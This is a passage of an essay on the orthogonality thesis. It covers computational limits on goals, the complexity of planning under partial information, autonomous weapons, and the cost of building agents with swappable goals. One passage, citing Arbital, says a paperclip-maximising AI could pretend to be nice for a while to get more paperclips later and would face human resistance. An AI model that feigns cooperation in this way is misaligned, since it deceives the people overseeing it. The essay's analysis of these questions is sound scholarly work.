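If "any goal" includes every patternless ranking, the thesis is false for nearly all goals. But the goals people argue about do have patterns. The phrase "as many paperclips as possible" and a definition of a paperclip are enough to rank all 2^300 worlds. The commenter suggested that defenders of the thesis need a different claim, namely that if an agent with some goal is possible, so is a significantly more intelligent agent with the same goal. This claim avoids the size problem, because a goal that fits in one agent also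 fits in a bigger one.

*How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) objects that memory and processing capacity constrain goals strongly, whereas Bostrom called the constraints weak. The objection is right for small machines. A thermostat could not have the goal of enforcing the tax code. But the constraints loosen as machines grow, and Armstrong defends the thesis only for highly intelligent agents. He says this loses nothing, because one can always make an agent less intelligent. That isn't quite true, since a goal that barely fits in an agent's memory may not survive if half the memory is removed. But the cases he gives up are unintelligent agents with complex goals, which few people worry about.

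### Clear goals that are computationally hopeless

A goal can be consistent, short and easy to check but still hopeless to pursue. Yudkowsky's example involves SHA-512, a hash function that turns any piece of data into a string of 512 zeros and ones, called a hash. Changing one letter of a document changes about half of the digits, with no apparent pattern. SHA-512's designers intended that nobody could work back from a hash to a document that produces it.

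Yudkowsky imagines an agent that wants the hash of the quantum state of the whole universe to be zero as often as possible. An easier goal would be to find a single file whose hash consists of 512 zeros. If hashes are as good as random, each file has a 1 in 2^512 chance of success, so brute force would take about 2^512 attempts on average, or 1.3 × 10^154. If every atom in the observable universe had tested a billion files a second since the Big Bang, the total would be about 4 × 10^106 attempts. A quantum computer running Grover's algorithm, a general method for speeding up searches, would still need roughly 10^77 steps.

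Yudkowsky observes that we couldn't achieve this goal even if aliens offered to pay us. The task is equally hard whatever the agent's reasons for attempting it. If a warehouse of famine relief would open only for a file with that hash, a machine whose goal was to feed people couldn't open it either.

### Goals that dictate how the agent thinks

Some goals specify the agent's thoughts as well as the result. Yudkowsky mentions the goal of making paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips. A commenter in another online discussion suggested "tile the universe in paper clips while believing that 4 is prime", and didn't know whether a mind could do it. The agent would have to avoid noticing that four paperclips make two rows of two, or else never use the belief in practical arithmetic, in which case we might doubt that the agent really holds it.

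It is easy to invent goals of this kind that rule out efficiency, such as making paperclips while choosing every action by exhaustive search. Yudkowsky therefore claims only that the thesis should cover goals that concern paperclips and don't specify how the agent thinks. The paperclip goal doesn't have this problem, because an agent that only wants paperclips is free to believe that 4 is not prime.

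### Having a goal, pursuing it and achieving it

In a footnote, Armstrong points out that an agent can have a logically impossible goal, such as disproving *modus ponens* within classical logic. *Modus ponens* is the rule for inferring "the street is wet" from "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the street is wet". An intelligent agent would soon realise that it had to prove classical logic inconsistent, which Armstrong notes mathematicians have occasionally tried to do. It could search skilfully for contradictions and never find one.

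So an agent may have a goal and pursue it competently without achieving it. Armstrong's own informal test depends only on outcomes, so it would not detect the logician's goal. The goal-directedness scale that Everitt and colleagues proposed can't measure it either, because random behaviour and full use of the agent's abilities both score zero on an impossible task, and the formula then divides zero by zero.

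Pursuing a goal well also doesn't require a perfect result. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a search for the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found a route in March 2003, and by June researchers had shown that no other route could be even a hundredth of one per cent shorter. It took them until May 2004, and the equivalent of about 85 years of computing on one machine, to prove that no route was shorter than Helsgaun's.

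Even the hash goal becomes manageable if the agent accepts partial success. Bitcoin miners earn money by finding data whose hash, under a related function, starts with many zero bits. Each additional zero bit doubles the expected work. An agent seeking as many leading zeros as possible could outperform everyone else, although it would never reach 512.

If efficiency means achieving the goal, no efficient algorithm can have the goal of making a number of apples both even and odd. That answers Armstrong's challenge to name such a goal, but only because nobody could achieve it, whatever their reason for trying.

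### How certain is "hopeless"?

Mathematicians have proved that some tasks are beyond every algorithm. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. It is less certain that finding a file with an all-zero hash is hard for every algorithm. Experts have found no short cut, but nobody has proved that there isn't one. A general proof that functions of this kind are hard to reverse would settle the P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Eurasia Review reported in December 2026 that the question was still open.

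Several assumptions that rested on similar evidence turned out to be false in 2026. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes time proportional to n^2, and after decades of attempts to improve on it, many researchers assumed that no algorithm could lower the exponent. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lowered it to 1.9992 with an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude had discovered. The same technique lowered the exponent for finding shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995. Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, then refuted the corresponding assumption for sums of five, seven or any larger odd number of terms.

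Researchers had used these assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard. Fischer (2026) now calls those results "vacuous" in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems*. The links between the problems are still correct, but a link to 3SUM is no longer evidence that a problem is hard.

For a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 cuts the running time by only about 2% at most, ignoring constant factors. Computers could already solve large 3SUM problems, so the improvement didn't make any infeasible goal feasible.

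The Exponential Time Hypothesis is closer to the hash example. It concerns 3SAT, the problem of whether some setting of n yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. The hypothesis was that the time needed in the worst case grows exponentially with n. OpenAI and Anthropic both found algorithms that refute it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new running time:

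2^(O(n log log n ÷ √(log n)))

The exponent now grows slightly more slowly than n. If the constant hidden in the O is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, a problem with a million variables would take about 2^967,000 steps instead of 2^1,000,000, which is just as infeasible. Brunner and colleagues recommend relying on an older and weaker assumption from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which the new algorithms don't contradict. They show that many of the old lower bounds still hold under it, with a marginally smaller exponent.

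In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each proved a hardness conjecture from 1979, VP ≠ VNP, which is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* explains that the proof doesn't automatically establish P ≠ NP. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) argues that the year's refutations of other hardness conjectures make it more important to prove lower bounds that rest on no hypothesis. For now, researchers look for such proofs in restricted models of computation.

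The latest news is indirect evidence that SHA-512 is still hard to reverse. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, but said that the US government's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected. One of those standards is a digital signature scheme built from hash functions, and some versions of it use SHA-512. A practical way of reversing SHA-512 would probably have threatened that scheme.

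A shortcut for SHA-512 would be terrible for security, but it would help the orthogonality thesis by turning one of its exceptions into a goal that an agent could pursue well.

### Do the exceptions leave anything of the thesis?

If its defenders can exclude every troublesome goal, the thesis might amount only to the claim that agents can pursue the goals that agents can pursue. Yudkowsky anticipates this problem and judges a goal's tractability only by how hard it is to find actions in the outside world that would achieve it. Suppose a machine could work out how to make paperclips as well as anyone, but kept losing interest in them or couldn't design a successor that wanted them, while machines that cared about all sapient life had no such trouble. He would count that as evidence against the thesis rather than as another exception.

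This suggests a simple test for goals about the outside world, which is to ask whether an equally capable agent would achieve the goal if it were paid to. If it would also fail, the goal is hopeless for everyone and isn't an important exception to the thesis. If it would succeed but every agent that wanted the result for its own sake would fail, the thesis is false. The apple and hash goals are hopeless for everyone. The test doesn't work for goals about the agent's own intelligence or beliefs, so those need separate exclusions.

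Armstrong considers a different charge of triviality, that the thesis is too obvious to need defending. He concedes that it may seem so to a moral anti-realist, someone who thinks there are no objective moral facts, but replies that the opposite view is surprisingly common. For example, András Kornai takes seriously the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. Mark Waser has argued that AIs that start under certain mild constraints will tend towards particular moralities. If either were right about all capable agents, the restricted thesis would be false, so it can't be trivial.

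None of the exceptions covers making paperclips. The goal is consistent and short, factories achieve it every day, and a machine can check its progress by counting. Finding the best plan may be too hard, as it can be for delivery routes, but an agent could still make an enormous number of paperclips. It might eventually melt down its own processors for wire, which would end its intelligence, but only as a side effect, and it could have been extremely efficient until then.

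Killing people isn't one of these goals either. Humans have done it throughout history, and doctors routinely establish whether someone is dead. Unlike "kill people out of hatred", the goal doesn't require the agent to have any particular feeling. Killing is wrong, but that doesn't make the goal contradictory, too long to describe or hard to compute.

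## How hard paperclip-making and killing are as computational problems

Making paperclips and killing people are both possible, but a possible goal can still be very hard to pursue well. This difficulty matters because Yudkowsky, on Arbital, sums up the orthogonality thesis by saying that agents are as tractable as their goals. A goal is tractable if a feasible amount of computation can find good plans for it, regardless of who is looking for them or why.

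The weak form of the thesis is that an agent with any tractable goal is possible. The strong form adds that the agent doesn't have to be twisted, wasteful or unable to reflect on itself. Both forms assume that the goal is tractable, so anyone applying them to paperclips must first show that making paperclips is tractable.

### The payment test

Yudkowsky imagines aliens who credibly offer people a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip they make. People could consider plans such as buying wire and machines, estimate how many paperclips each plan would yield, and choose one that yielded a lot. Even if the aliens offered a galaxy's worth of resources per paperclip, people would still harvest and eat food, because starving workers make fewer paperclips. By contrast, no one could achieve the hash goal, however much the aliens paid.

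The payment separates the difficulty of a task from the difficulty of caring about it. According to the strong form, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do at least as well as you, or a superintelligent version of you, could do for pay. That would be false if any agent that truly wanted paperclips had to be too unintelligent to notice that they were pointless. So the test can show that the task is manageable, but whether wanting the result for its own sake adds difficulty needs a separate argument.

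The test is more convincing for a trillion paperclips than for a galaxy full of them. Companies already make paperclips in bulk, but nobody has turned an asteroid into paperclips, so we can only guess how hard that would be. But the task would be equally hard for a superintelligence working for pay and one that wanted the paperclips, so our ignorance isn't a reason to doubt one more than the other.

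### Two factual questions

The paperclip maker has to work out how many paperclips a policy π would produce and how to find a π that produces many. Yudkowsky connects these two questions with the philosopher David Hume's complaint that writers on morality slide from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be. Both questions are about what is. If the machine took a person apart for raw material, it would only have calculated that doing so led to more paperclips, not expressed a low opinion of human life.

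Computer scientists have worked out how hard such questions are. They usually call an algorithm fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They sort problems into classes, and call a problem complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

*The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* covers agents that see only part of their environment, act for a limited number of steps, and follow a policy short enough to write down. Calculating such a policy's exact score is complete for a class called PP, which includes questions such as whether a random process ends in "yes" more than half the time. Finding the best short policy is complete for a harder class, NP^PP. Solutions to NP problems are quick to check, while solutions to NP^PP problems are quick to check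 only with instant answers to PP questions. Checking a policy means calculating its score, which is already hard, and the agent must also search through all the short policies.

Estimating how often a policy succeeds is much easier than calculating it exactly. A hundred coin tosses can come out in 2^100 ways, too many for any agent to add up, and an exact answer may depend on a tiny margin. But an agent with a good simulator could run the policy 10,000 times and count the successes, which would usually give an estimate within about one percentage point of the true rate.

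### Planning when the agent can see everything

Finding a policy is easiest when the agent always knows what state the world is in. The standard model of this case is a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible states and actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each step. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

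Suppose a paperclip machine is either sharp or worn. A sharp machine makes 10 paperclips an hour, and each hour of work has a 50% chance of leaving it worn. A worn machine makes 4 an hour and stays worn until it is serviced. Servicing takes an hour, during which the machine makes nothing, and leaves it sharp.

The agent can work backwards from the end. In the last hour it should run the machine whatever its condition. With two hours left and a worn machine, running it twice gives 4 + 4 = 8 paperclips, while servicing it first gives 0 + 10 = 10. With two hours left and a sharp machine, running it gives 10 now plus an average of 7 in the last hour, or 17. The agent can then use these results to work out what to do with three hours left:

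| Hours left | If the machine is sharp | If the machine is worn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run it (10 paperclips expected) | Run it (4) |
| 2 | Run it (17) | Service it (10) |
| 3 | Run it (23.5) | Service it (17) |

This method is called dynamic programming. With at most K states, K actions and K steps, it takes on the order of K^4 operations (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026, *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*). For K = 100 that is 100 million operations, which a laptop can do in about a second. Trying every policy instead would mean comparing 100^10,000 policies.

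The method's weakness is that it needs a list of all the states. A factory with 100 machines, each sharp or worn, has 2^100 states, although an engineer could describe it on one page. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2011) shows that when problems are described this compactly, finding even an approximately optimal policy is EXP-hard, so provably no polynomial-time algorithm can do it in every case. Planning is therefore feasible in general only for fully observed problems whose states are few enough to list.

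### Planning with partial information

Real agents rarely see everything. Suppose the agent can't inspect its machine and sees only whether the latest paperclip is bent. One bent paperclip might be bad luck, but five in a row suggest the machine is worn, so the best action may depend on everything the agent has seen and done. With two actions and two possible observations at each step, there are 4^100 possible histories after 100 steps, or about 1.6 × 10^60. A complete policy must specify an action for each of them.

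In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that finding the best policy for such problems is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is limited. PSPACE is the set of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. If the agent gets no observations at all, the problem is NP-complete, which is probably easier but still hard. They also found that even after unlimited computation in advance, an agent most likely couldn't follow the best policy efficiently as events unfolded.

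"Most likely" is necessary because nobody has proved that PSPACE-complete problems need more than polynomial time. But a fast algorithm for one of them would also solve every NP problem quickly, so anyone who believes that P ≠ NP should expect no such algorithm.

Planning is even harder without a time limit. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) prove in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that no algorithm can always decide correctly whether there is a plan with more than a given probability of success. Similar results hold for an agent that tries to maximise its total reward over unlimited time or its long-run average reward.

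An immortal agent that wants paperclips forever may therefore face questions that no computer can answer. But it can still plan well if it gives less weight to later paperclips. Suppose each day's paperclips count for 1% less than those of the day before. Everything after the first 1,000 days then contributes less than one part in 20,000 of the greatest possible total, so the agent can ignore it and choose a plan very close to the best. Deciding whether the best plan scores above an exact threshold may still be impossible, but making paperclips rarely requires knowing that.

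### Perfect plans and good plans

The weak form can still apply to paperclip-making despite these results. Making paperclips in the real world means planning with partial information, which is PSPACE-hard, but that would make the goal intractable only if pursuing it well meant finding the best possible plan. Feeding a city involves the same kind of planning, and people manage it every day.

A small example shows the difference. A factory has a budget of 10 and can buy any of three machines, one of each kind:

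| Machine | Cost | Paperclips made | Paperclips per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 30 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 20 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 20 | 4 |

A manager who buys the machine with the best yield per unit of cost will choose A. That leaves 4, which isn't enough for another machine, so the factory makes 30 paperclips. Buying B and C would have used the whole budget and made 40. The simple rule misses a quarter of the possible output, but a manager who follows it is still pursuing paperclips.

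The manager can check every combination of three machines, but 100 machines have 2^100 combinations, and nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best one. This is the knapsack problem, named after filling a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable items. It is NP-hard, but fast methods can get as close to the best answer as the manager likes.

One of them is to round the yields. Suppose the manager can choose from 1,000 machines, each affordable on its own, and the most productive makes a million paperclips. The manager rounds every yield down to a multiple of 10 and finds the best combination for the rounded numbers. Rounding lowers each yield by less than 10 paperclips, or less than 10,000 in total. Since the best combination makes at least a million, the loss is below 1%. Rounding also leaves far fewer possible totals, so dynamic programming can find the cheapest way to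 reach each one.

Such methods have existed since 1975 and are still improving. In *A Note on Truly Subquadratic Time FPTAS for Knapsack*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) compare how the methods' running times grow as the permitted error ε shrinks. The 1975 method's running time has a term of (1/ε)^4, which the new method reduces to (1/ε)^1.981. For an error of 1%, the term falls from 100 million to about 9,000, ignoring constants and smaller factors. The latest gain comes from the new algorithms for 3SUM. In the three-machine example, an error of 1% would guarantee the perfect answer, because the only possible totals are 0, 20, 30 and 40.

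Other planning problems are harder. Lusena and colleagues show that when an agent has only partial information, no fast algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy in every case unless P = PSPACE. They add that many particular cases can still be solved quickly and nearly optimally, so an agent can do very well without that guarantee.

Later work has identified some of the easier cases. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, noticed that a classic hardness proof relies on problems in which the agent learns nothing about the hidden state. They showed that near-optimal planning takes much less computation if observations are at least somewhat informative, however the hidden state changes over time. For example, a faulty sensor might show the true state half the time and a random one otherwise.

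Dobson and colleagues prove a similar result under a weaker condition, that the agent can guess the hidden state correctly with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. If ρ is one half, the chance of ten wrong guesses in a row is at most 1 in 1,024. At least one recent guess was therefore almost certainly right. If the agent knew which one, it could forget everything before that moment. It doesn't know, so it keeps track of how likely each recent guess is to have been the last correct one. Apart from some constants and minor factors, the running time is

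(A × O × S × H ÷ ε)^(C × log(H ÷ ε) ÷ ρ)

A, O and S are the numbers of actions, observations and hidden states, H is the number of steps, ε is the permitted loss of reward and C is a constant. The running time is called "quasipolynomial" because its exponent grows only as a logarithm. A problem of size n might take n^(log n) operations instead of 2^n. For n = 1,000, that means about 10^30 operations instead of 10^301, which is still too many.

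### Kind and cruel goals face the same limits

In all of these models, the planner is given the reward along with the description of the world, and the reward doesn't appear in the running time above. Dobson and colleagues mention deciding when to feed a baby, whose hunger the parent can't observe directly, and treating a patient based on a medical history. Both are kind acts that require planning with partial information. If someone takes a hard problem about saving patients and relabels each saved patient as a paperclip, the mathematics doesn't change.

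In a comment on Armstrong's *Non-orthogonality implies uncontrollable superintelligence* (2012), Yudkowsky states his symmetry reply in general form, for any criterion a system might use to choose among predicted consequences. The complexity results support him to the extent that they single out no criterion. Another commenter, Wei Dai, replied that the only practical way to build a superintelligence might restrict its goals. That may be true, but the restriction would come from how people build such systems, not from how hard the planning is.

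The relabelling argument shows only that kind and cruel goals are equally hard when they have the same mathematical form. Real-world goals may have different forms, which can make some easier than others. For example, an agent that gets the same reward whatever it does has nothing to plan. Counting paperclips is also much easier than judging whether a person's life is going well, so an agent making paperclips gets clearer information about its progress than one trying to improve people's lives. If one of these two goals is easier, it is probably making paperclips.

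### Killing and the machines that already do it

Killing people passes the payment test, since mercenaries have killed for money. Armies have also organised killing on an enormous scale, and Armstrong's survey of human motives includes people who killed because they wanted to. These killers all knew what death was, so understanding death doesn't make killing impossible.

A cruise missile's trigger is at the other extreme, since it understands nothing. Armstrong remarks that nobody expects it to block detonation on the grounds that people will die, and asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would behave the same way. The trigger proves little, because it has no concept of a person, but it shows that a mechanism can kill without any moral restraint. Any such restraint would therefore have to appear at some higher level of ability.

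Some abilities between those extremes are neutral. A commenter on Armstrong's 2012 post mentioned simultaneous localisation and mapping, in which a robot maps an unfamiliar place while working out its own position on the map. The technique works equally well for a search-and-rescue robot and for one that hunts people, because the facts about a building are the same for both. The commenter wouldn't expect anyone to build a working AI that thinks 1 + 1 = 3, but did expect people to build AIs that use arithmetic for very different ends.

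In the same discussion, another commenter argued that if morality is objective, a superintelligence couldn't get it wrong, just as it couldn't get a sum wrong. This might be true of its beliefs, but the hunting robot uses its map to find people, and a correct belief that killing is wrong would stop it only if its design connected that belief to its choices.

A UN group of government experts has been drafting rules for machines that choose their own targets, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a human sets the parameters of the target. In a UN transcript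 from 2026, the group's chair explains that this includes a weapon that is given a category of targets and selects which objects in that category to engage.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, in a working paper of August 2026, called the group's definition workable and urged governments not to weaken it. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript from later that month. In November a conference in Geneva gave the experts two more years to develop an international instrument, A News reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The conference did not agree that the instrument must be legally binding.

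This is good evidence that governments consider such weapons feasible, but a definition in a diplomatic text doesn't show that any weapon works well. The evidence that they have been used is weaker. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that armed drones able to strike independently have already appeared in a few conflict zones, though not on a wide scale.

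The definition also doesn't require a weapon to have killing as its final goal, or even to kill. The experts' text covers systems that only damage objects or cause injury. By Armstrong's informal test, a drone that finds and destroys a certain kind of vehicle might have the goal of hitting that vehicle without preferring outcomes in which people die. In a video message of May 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres condemned machines with the "power and discretion" to take lives without human control. Discretion over targets is worrying in itself, but a machine could have it without having any preference for people to die.

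Autonomous weapons show that software can carry out parts of the task of killing without a human making each decision. We can't use them to answer Armstrong's question about the ultra-smart bomb, because a weapon can meet the definition of autonomous regardless of how much it understands. The best evidence about killers who understand what they are doing still comes from humans.

### When opponents resist

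Hitting a specified target is a narrow task because someone else has decided what counts as success, where the machine will operate and when it should stop. "Kill as many people as possible" is an open-ended goal with no natural stopping point, and nearly everyone would try to stop a machine from pursuing it. Being able to do the narrow task is weak evidence of being able to achieve the open-ended goal, just as a robot that can bend wire may be unable to run a steel company.

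Even narrow tasks can go wrong when circumstances change. Laurent Gisel of the Red Cross, in UN Geneva's *Autonomous weapon controls*, points out that a fighter may surrender or be wounded, civilians may enter the area, and a weapon may face a situation nobody anticipated. The law protects civilians and fighters who have surrendered or been wounded, so a lawful weapon must recognize them. A machine built to kill indiscriminately wouldn't have to, so in this respect lawful killing is the harder problem, though unanticipated situations could defeat either kind of machine.

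Opponents make planning harder in a further way. In the paperclip factory, the chance of wear didn't depend on what the agent intended. An opponent can work out the agent's policy and choose the response that hurts it most, so the agent may want the policy whose worst result is best:

best guaranteed score = the maximum over π of the minimum over σ of V(π, σ)

Here σ is the opponent's policy and V(π, σ) is the agent's expected score when both policies are in use.

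Suppose a paperclip-making machine must store its stock in one of two warehouses. The north warehouse would preserve 100 paperclips and the damp south one only 60. Without opposition, the machine would choose the north and keep all 100. Now suppose an inspector can search one warehouse and will confiscate anything there. If the machine always chooses the north, an inspector who knows this will take everything. If it chooses the north 37.5% of the time, it keeps an average of 37.5 paperclips whichever warehouse the inspector searches, and no other policy guarantees a higher average. The calculation would be the same if the stock were vaccines and the inspector were a thief.

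An open-ended paperclip maker would also face opponents, since people would object to losing their steel, farmland and eventually their lives. According to Arbital, such a machine could pretend to be nice for a while if that led to more paperclips later. A machine with the goal of protecting everyone would have to deal with murderers. Any goal can meet resistance, although one that most people share will meet less.

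An agent's success at open-ended killing therefore depends on how its abilities and resources compare with those of the people and machines defending against it. Individual killers have usually faced far stronger opponents, and nobody has ever had the means to defeat everyone else. This may make the goal very hard to achieve, but it would be just as hard for an equally capable agent that killed for pay.

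## What it costs to build an agent for an arbitrary goal

An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake may be possible but too slow or clumsy to matter. According to the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, the goal would not be the cause, because wanting paperclips adds nothing to the difficulty of making them. Whether that is right depends partly on the agent's design, because some designs keep the goal separate from the skill and others mix the two.

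### Two ways to build a paperclip maker

The machine described earlier makes 10 paperclips an hour when sharp and 4 when worn. An agent with a swappable goal would run it using three separate parts. A world model predicts the results of each action, for example that an hour's work has a 50% chance of wearing out a sharp machine. A planner goes through the possible plans and uses the world model to predict their results. The goal, written as a reward or utility function, scores each result. The agent takes the first step of the best-scoring plan, observes what happens and plans again.

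Suppose the owner decides to sell the machine and now cares only that it is sharp at the end of the day. An engineer can replace the scoring rule and leave the other two parts alone. Using the information the agent already has about how machines wear, the planner will then schedule the last hour for servicing the machine instead of running it.

The other design has no separate parts to replace. Training starts with a policy that acts more or less at random. When an action leads to more paperclips than usual, the training algorithm makes that action more likely in similar situations. After enough practice, the policy amounts to "service a worn machine unless this is the last hour, and otherwise run it". This is as good as the planner's policy and takes almost no computation to follow. But the policy contains no estimate of how fast machines wear. If the owner wants a sharp machine to sell,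 this agent will still run the machine in the last hour, leaving it worn at least half the time.

Computer scientists call the first design model-based and the second model-free. Many real systems combine elements of both.

### Why swappable goals cost more

*Orthogonality is expensive* (Beren, 2023) argues that engineers build agents of the second kind because they are much more efficient. One reason is that they choose actions faster. A planner may have to compare a huge number of plans before every move, while a trained policy needs only one pass through a neural network. Training the policy takes a lot of computation, but it is done once and the result is reused for every later decision.

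The other reason is that an agent ready for any goal might have to learn everything about its surroundings. An agent trained only to make paperclips can ignore anything that doesn't affect paperclips, such as the colour of the factory walls. But if its owner might later tell it to repaint the factory, it has to learn the colour too. An agent ready for any goal also couldn't rely on short cuts that work for only one goal.

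Beren concludes that full flexibility takes too many resources to be practical, and that different designs will strike different balances between flexibility and specialisation. How steep this trade-off is would help determine whether the future contains a few very general systems or many narrow ones.

Beren presents the trade-off as a consequence of the no-free-lunch theorem, which is roughly that no method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. The theorem gives the argument little support, because most possible problems have no pattern at all, while goals in a real factory have a lot in common, since they all involve the same machines and physics. How much an agent loses by being flexible therefore has to be measured.

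### One odd goal or every goal

Beren's original essay, *Orthogonality is expensive*, treats the orthogonality thesis as the claim that goals are swappable. The version later posted on a discussion forum under the same title distinguishes two kinds of orthogonality. Orthogonality in design means that someone could build a system for any goal, while orthogonality at run time means that one system could switch between arbitrary goals while operating. Beren's argument is only about orthogonality at run time. A reader complained that this distinction had been in a footnote even though design was the core of the thesis. Beren agreed, promised to move it into the main text, and suggested "well factoredness" as a better name for the essay's subject.

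The two claims differ in the order of "every" and "some":

- Design: for every goal, there is some agent that pursues it well.
- Run time: there is some agent that can pursue every goal well.

Armstrong's challenge concerns only the design claim, that for each goal someone could build an agent to pursue it. This doesn't require a single agent that could pursue every goal. An engineer who will only ever want paperclips can train a policy for paperclips and avoid the overhead of making it flexible enough to pursue other goals.

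Beren's argument slightly supports the design claim. If specialising reduces the resources an agent needs, an agent with one fixed and peculiar goal can benefit in ways that a general-purpose assistant can't. The argument would count against the thesis only if specialising worked for some goals and failed for others, and Beren gives no reason to expect that.

These savings would be smaller for an open-ended goal. A machine that bends wire in one factory can ignore politics, but a machine whose goal was to make as many paperclips as possible would need to understand steel markets, the law and the people who might try to stop it. A machine whose goal was to protect everyone would need much the same knowledge, so I expect the two to cost about the same to build, as the strong form predicts.

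Another reader commented that foundation models, the large networks trained on huge collections of data, have limited swappability. They are good at pursuing any goal that is plausible given their training data, or roughly any goal a human might have. Making paperclips for an employer would qualify, but wanting paperclips above all else might not. A third reader suggested that a system trained to chat would be easy to align with banter and hard to align with power-seeking, and that the reverse would be true of a system trained on long games. These comments are about which goals are easy to give a system with a certain kind of training, so they are more useful for predicting what people will build than for deciding what is possible.

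### How much more must a flexible agent learn?

Computer scientists have worked out the price of flexibility exactly for simple environments. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, study an agent that explores an unfamiliar environment without any rewards and learns its goal only afterwards. It must then produce a policy that scores within ε of the best possible. Suppose there are S states and A actions, and each attempt lasts H steps. When ε is small, the number of attempts the agent needs grows as follows, ignoring constants and logarithms:

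goal known in advance, or taken from a modest list: H³ × S × A ÷ ε²

any goal at all: H³ × S² × A ÷ ε²

The second formula is S times the first, so in an environment with 1,000 states, an agent that must be ready for any goal could need about 1,000 times as much experience as an agent with one goal. It needs more because it has to estimate the probability of each possible next state, while an agent with one goal only has to estimate how good its next state will be on average.

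This supports Beren's claim about run time. But the first formula doesn't depend on what the reward is for, so the guarantee is the same whether the agent explores with paperclips or vaccines in mind. Preparing for a modest list of goals takes hardly more exploration than preparing for one, but preparing for goals that nobody has listed takes much more.

Both formulas describe the worst case. The 2020 paper *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* had already proved that one period of exploration can be enough for arbitrarily many goals, though its guarantee required more attempts. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) shows that the extra difficulty of preparing for arbitrary goals can disappear in environments where rewards and the chances of moving between states depend linearly on a known set of features.

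### Agents that receive their goal after training

Researchers have also built agents that train without a goal and receive one later, an approach called zero-shot reinforcement learning. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, require such an agent to produce a good policy almost immediately after receiving a goal, with no further training or planning.

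Building an agent for an arbitrary goal would be easy if practicality didn't matter, because one could list every possible goal and train a policy for each. But even with only 100 states, each either good or bad, there would be 2^100 goals, so a practical method has to use what the goals have in common.

Their approach is to predict where a policy will take the agent, separately from how good it is to be there. Suppose a policy for the paperclip machine leads on average to six hours of running it sharp and four hours of running it worn. If the goal is paperclips, the policy scores 6 × 10 + 4 × 4 = 76. If the goal is instead to avoid noise, and a sharp machine costs 1 point an hour and a worn one 3, the same policy scores −18. The agent can score the policy for any goal without running the machine again. In symbols:

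Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) × r(s′)

Here M(s, a, s′) is the expected number of future visits to state s′ after taking action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. The reward for being in s′ is r(s′), and Q(s, a) is the resulting score, which depends on the goal only through r.

The agent has to find a good policy as well as score one, so Touati and colleagues train a family of policies, each labelled by a short list of numbers, usually 50. Given a goal, the agent uses a simple calculation to turn it into a label, then follows the policy with that label. Fifty numbers can't describe every goal, so the policies are exactly optimal only for a limited family of rewards, and approximate for the rest.

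Sometimes a few features are enough for many goals. Suppose an agent can step left or right on a ring of a million positions. Touati and colleagues show that two features are enough, the sine and cosine of the position's angle, because all the destinations are related in the same way. An obvious method would use a million features, one for each destination.

They tested 11 methods on 13 tasks, which included reaching places in a maze and making simulated animals walk, run or jump. The best method, forward-backward representations, scored 81% as high as agents that had trained on the same data with the rewards included. With the most favourable data it reached 85%. The environments were small and contained no randomness, and the method can't be expected to work on tasks very different from anything in its data.

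Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, tried a harder problem, controlling a simulated human body. They trained an agent called Meta Motivo using recordings of human movement but no tasks. They then gave it 45 different rewards and compared it with specialists trained from scratch for each one. They also tested a planner with a perfect model of the simulation, which is close to the fully swappable design.

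| Agent | Average reward | Share of specialists' average |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist retrained for each goal | 249.7 | 100% |
| Planner with a perfect model | 178.5 | 71% |
| Meta Motivo | 151.7 | 61% |
| Larger version of Meta Motivo | 179.9 | 72% |

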